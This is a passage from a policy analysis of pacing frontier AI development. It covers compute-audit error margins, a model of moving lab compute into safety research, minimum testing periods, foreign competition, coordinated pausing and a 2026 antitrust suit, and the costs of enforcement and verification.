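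If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reports using 20% on capability research might be using 26%. An auditor could still tell 20% from 66%. But the company in the example without pacing spends only 4% of its computing on research that doesn't improve capabilities, less than the possible error. An auditor could therefore confirm a large shift away from capability research without being able to tell whether a developer had doubled its safety work.

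The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that governments first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, then encourage a company to move resources elsewhere only once it passes a threshold. This avoids giving up medical or economic benefits for a danger that may not arise, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has passed the threshold.

### Who should give up the computing

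In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a lab that is legally required to do more safety research should take the chips for it from customers or from capability research. The model starts with a lab that puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At this "full speed", the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, as in Gan's model of racing labs.

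Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*). The speed at which knowledge grows depends on safety's share of computing, *s*:

speed relative to the start = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Half of a lab's learning comes from watching its deployed models, which needs no dedicated computing. The other half comes from dedicated computing and has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of computing used for safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

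A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services grows with the square root of customers' computing, so cutting their share of computing from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by only 11.5%. The safety share can then nearly triple to 14.8%, while capability research keeps its 50%.

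If the lab also does more of the safety work early, when the knowledge can protect more of what follows, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). *H* falls by almost half, from 1.39 at full speed to about 0.71 in the safer case. If the probability starts at 25% instead, the same policy reduces it to 14%.

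Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of average service during the 18 months, or less than 0.4% of the services they would receive over five years. The best policy Gan tested, which also took computing from capability research, reduced the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point more.

Taking computing from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also delays better models. Because total computing keeps growing, halving the research share postpones the end of the period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if computing stayed constant.

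Whether customers or capability research is the better source of computing for safety work depends on what happens to the research chips after the period ends. If they can all go to customers, delay hurts customers a lot, and the computing should come from customers' share. Capability research should contribute too if customers' share after the period would be below 63.5%, or if research starts with more than about 64% of the computing. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the better source, contrary to the baseline result.

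The 51% isn't a forecast. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%. If safety research is less productive than that, the policy achieves less. The model also assumes one lab, no rival that reacts, and a regulator that can see how the lab uses its chips, so it is better evidence on who should pay under a shared rule than on whether such a rule would work. It also concerns research that makes future AI systems safer, and offers little evidence on how long to test the next one.

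### Minimums, small firms and foreign rivals

A fixed minimum testing period can become a target. A company that used to test for six weeks might stop after the 20 business days that regulators regard as suitable, and the number of days doesn't show how thoroughly it tested. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a post reported by Axios that pacing should mean labs having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

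Qi also prefers a standard that the product must meet. In Qi's model, the right standard produces the best outcome for society, and a weaker one is still better than none. But someone has to define the standard, and Qi notes that the European bodies writing technical standards for other parts of the AI Act have repeatedly run late. A standard for loss of control would be even harder to define, since testers have no settled way to measure that danger. Until they do, a minimum testing time may be the best rule available, because an auditor can verify how many days a company tested. Regulators could discourage companies from stopping at the minimum by requiring them to publish what each test found in its last week, since serious faults found that late would show that testing ended too soon.

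The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a more flexible rule based on each company's risk. The rule would give companies a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and would let them move faster when they had a strong argument that doing so was safe. The group thinks this rule would be ideal if governments applied it well. But estimating risk takes judgment, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with fixed shares of computing.

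Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws such as SB 53, because "overly prescriptive legislation" could turn into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this gradual approach is naive if, as Amodei expects, extremely powerful AI is only a year or two away. A reasonable middle course would be to require companies to report the time, token budget and staff hours behind each test, without prescribing any particular test. This would give legislators the figures they need to set a sensible minimum later.

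Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. The $1.5 million in labour for four teams is 0.002% of Anthropic's yearly revenue but 30% of a start-up's if it takes in $5 million. Few start-ups that size train models large enough for the EU's systemic-risk rules to apply, though. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's code assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to change it. Small firms can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations, and the exemption for models no more dangerous than an earlier one should apply to many companies behind the leaders.

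Foreign rivals are a more serious problem. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a covered model there, including the leading American companies. But as Qi points out, a developer can release a model elsewhere first. The EU also has less influence over a developer that doesn't need European customers.

A national waiting period gives foreign developers time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same takeoff scenario to agreements between countries, assumes that the follower starts six months behind and gets half as much protection from its safety work. If the follower didn't slow down, a 126-day delay would use up more than two thirds of that lead, and the less careful developer might then be the first to build the most dangerous models. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about a fifth.

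The follower might slow down somewhat, because it learns from the leader's research and has less to copy when the leader waits. The AI Futures Project considers pacing within the US valuable despite competition from China, but wants it to become international as early as possible. While the lead is several months, foreign competition is a weak objection to a rule that requires only a few weeks of testing. The objection becomes much stronger if the lead shrinks to weeks.

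### Joint restraint and antitrust law

Developers could try to agree on rules without a government. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that company pauses the relevant work and other developers, once notified, do the same until adequate precautions are in place. Without such a scheme, the company that tests most thoroughly is the most likely to find a reason to pause, and its rivals can keep working when it does. If they have to pause too, finding a danger puts the company at much less of a disadvantage.

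An agreement like that may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is public. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies expressed agreement the same day. They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" statement from July.

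The plaintiffs object to private agreements among competitors. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down for safety on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, argues that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" is itself dangerous.

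Amodei had foreseen this problem in his essay, where he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies or "at least enable" them, and sought a narrow antitrust waiver for that purpose. A waiver would let companies discuss a common testing period but wouldn't force any of them to keep to it. Companies could also use it as cover for agreements that protect profits, such as a joint delay of cheaper models.

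Legislation avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. A minimum testing period is also easier to defend than a general slowdown, because companies can still compete on price, quality and everything else. The lawsuit is therefore more a reason to set shared rules by law than a reason to avoid them. Still, the fear of being sued may make companies reluctant to exchange the test methods and incident reports that would help regulators write good rules.

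### What enforcement would cost, and who would pay

Calculating the hash in Wang's proposal takes almost no compute, and comparing it with the model in use takes seconds. Detecting a model that the developer never registered is harder. An auditor would need records of which model the developer used for each piece of internal work. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would contain these records, so one logging system could support both rules.

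If disclosures came every two weeks with 30 project descriptions in each, an auditor of those logs would receive 780 descriptions a year. At half a day each, checking them would take about a year and a half of one person's time, or $750,000 at the rate assumed earlier. That is a small expense for a leading developer, but it excludes the logging software, secure offices and any technical checks on the chips.

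Governments need staff too. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code want 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total working on the Act. They also want technical specialists to be paid much more than usual. If each person cost $200,000 a year, a staff of 200 would cost $40 million a year.

European taxpayers pay for the AI Office, while developers pay for the evaluations that the code requires. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one that works for free, as METR did at Anthropic, can't take on many clients. A compulsory levy could fund auditors without letting developers choose them. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise $68 million a year, more than the whole European team would cost. Gan mentions the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that a tax on AI chips might fund safety research. The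 same tax could also pay for audits, and small firms would pay little because they use few chips.

Checking that a company isn't secretly training a model is harder. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as promising to monitor, because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that it might take around a year to put measures in place, such as repeating computations to confirm that a data centre's output is what its owner says it is. A government that waits for an agreement before paying for this work would be unable to verify the agreement for much of its first year.
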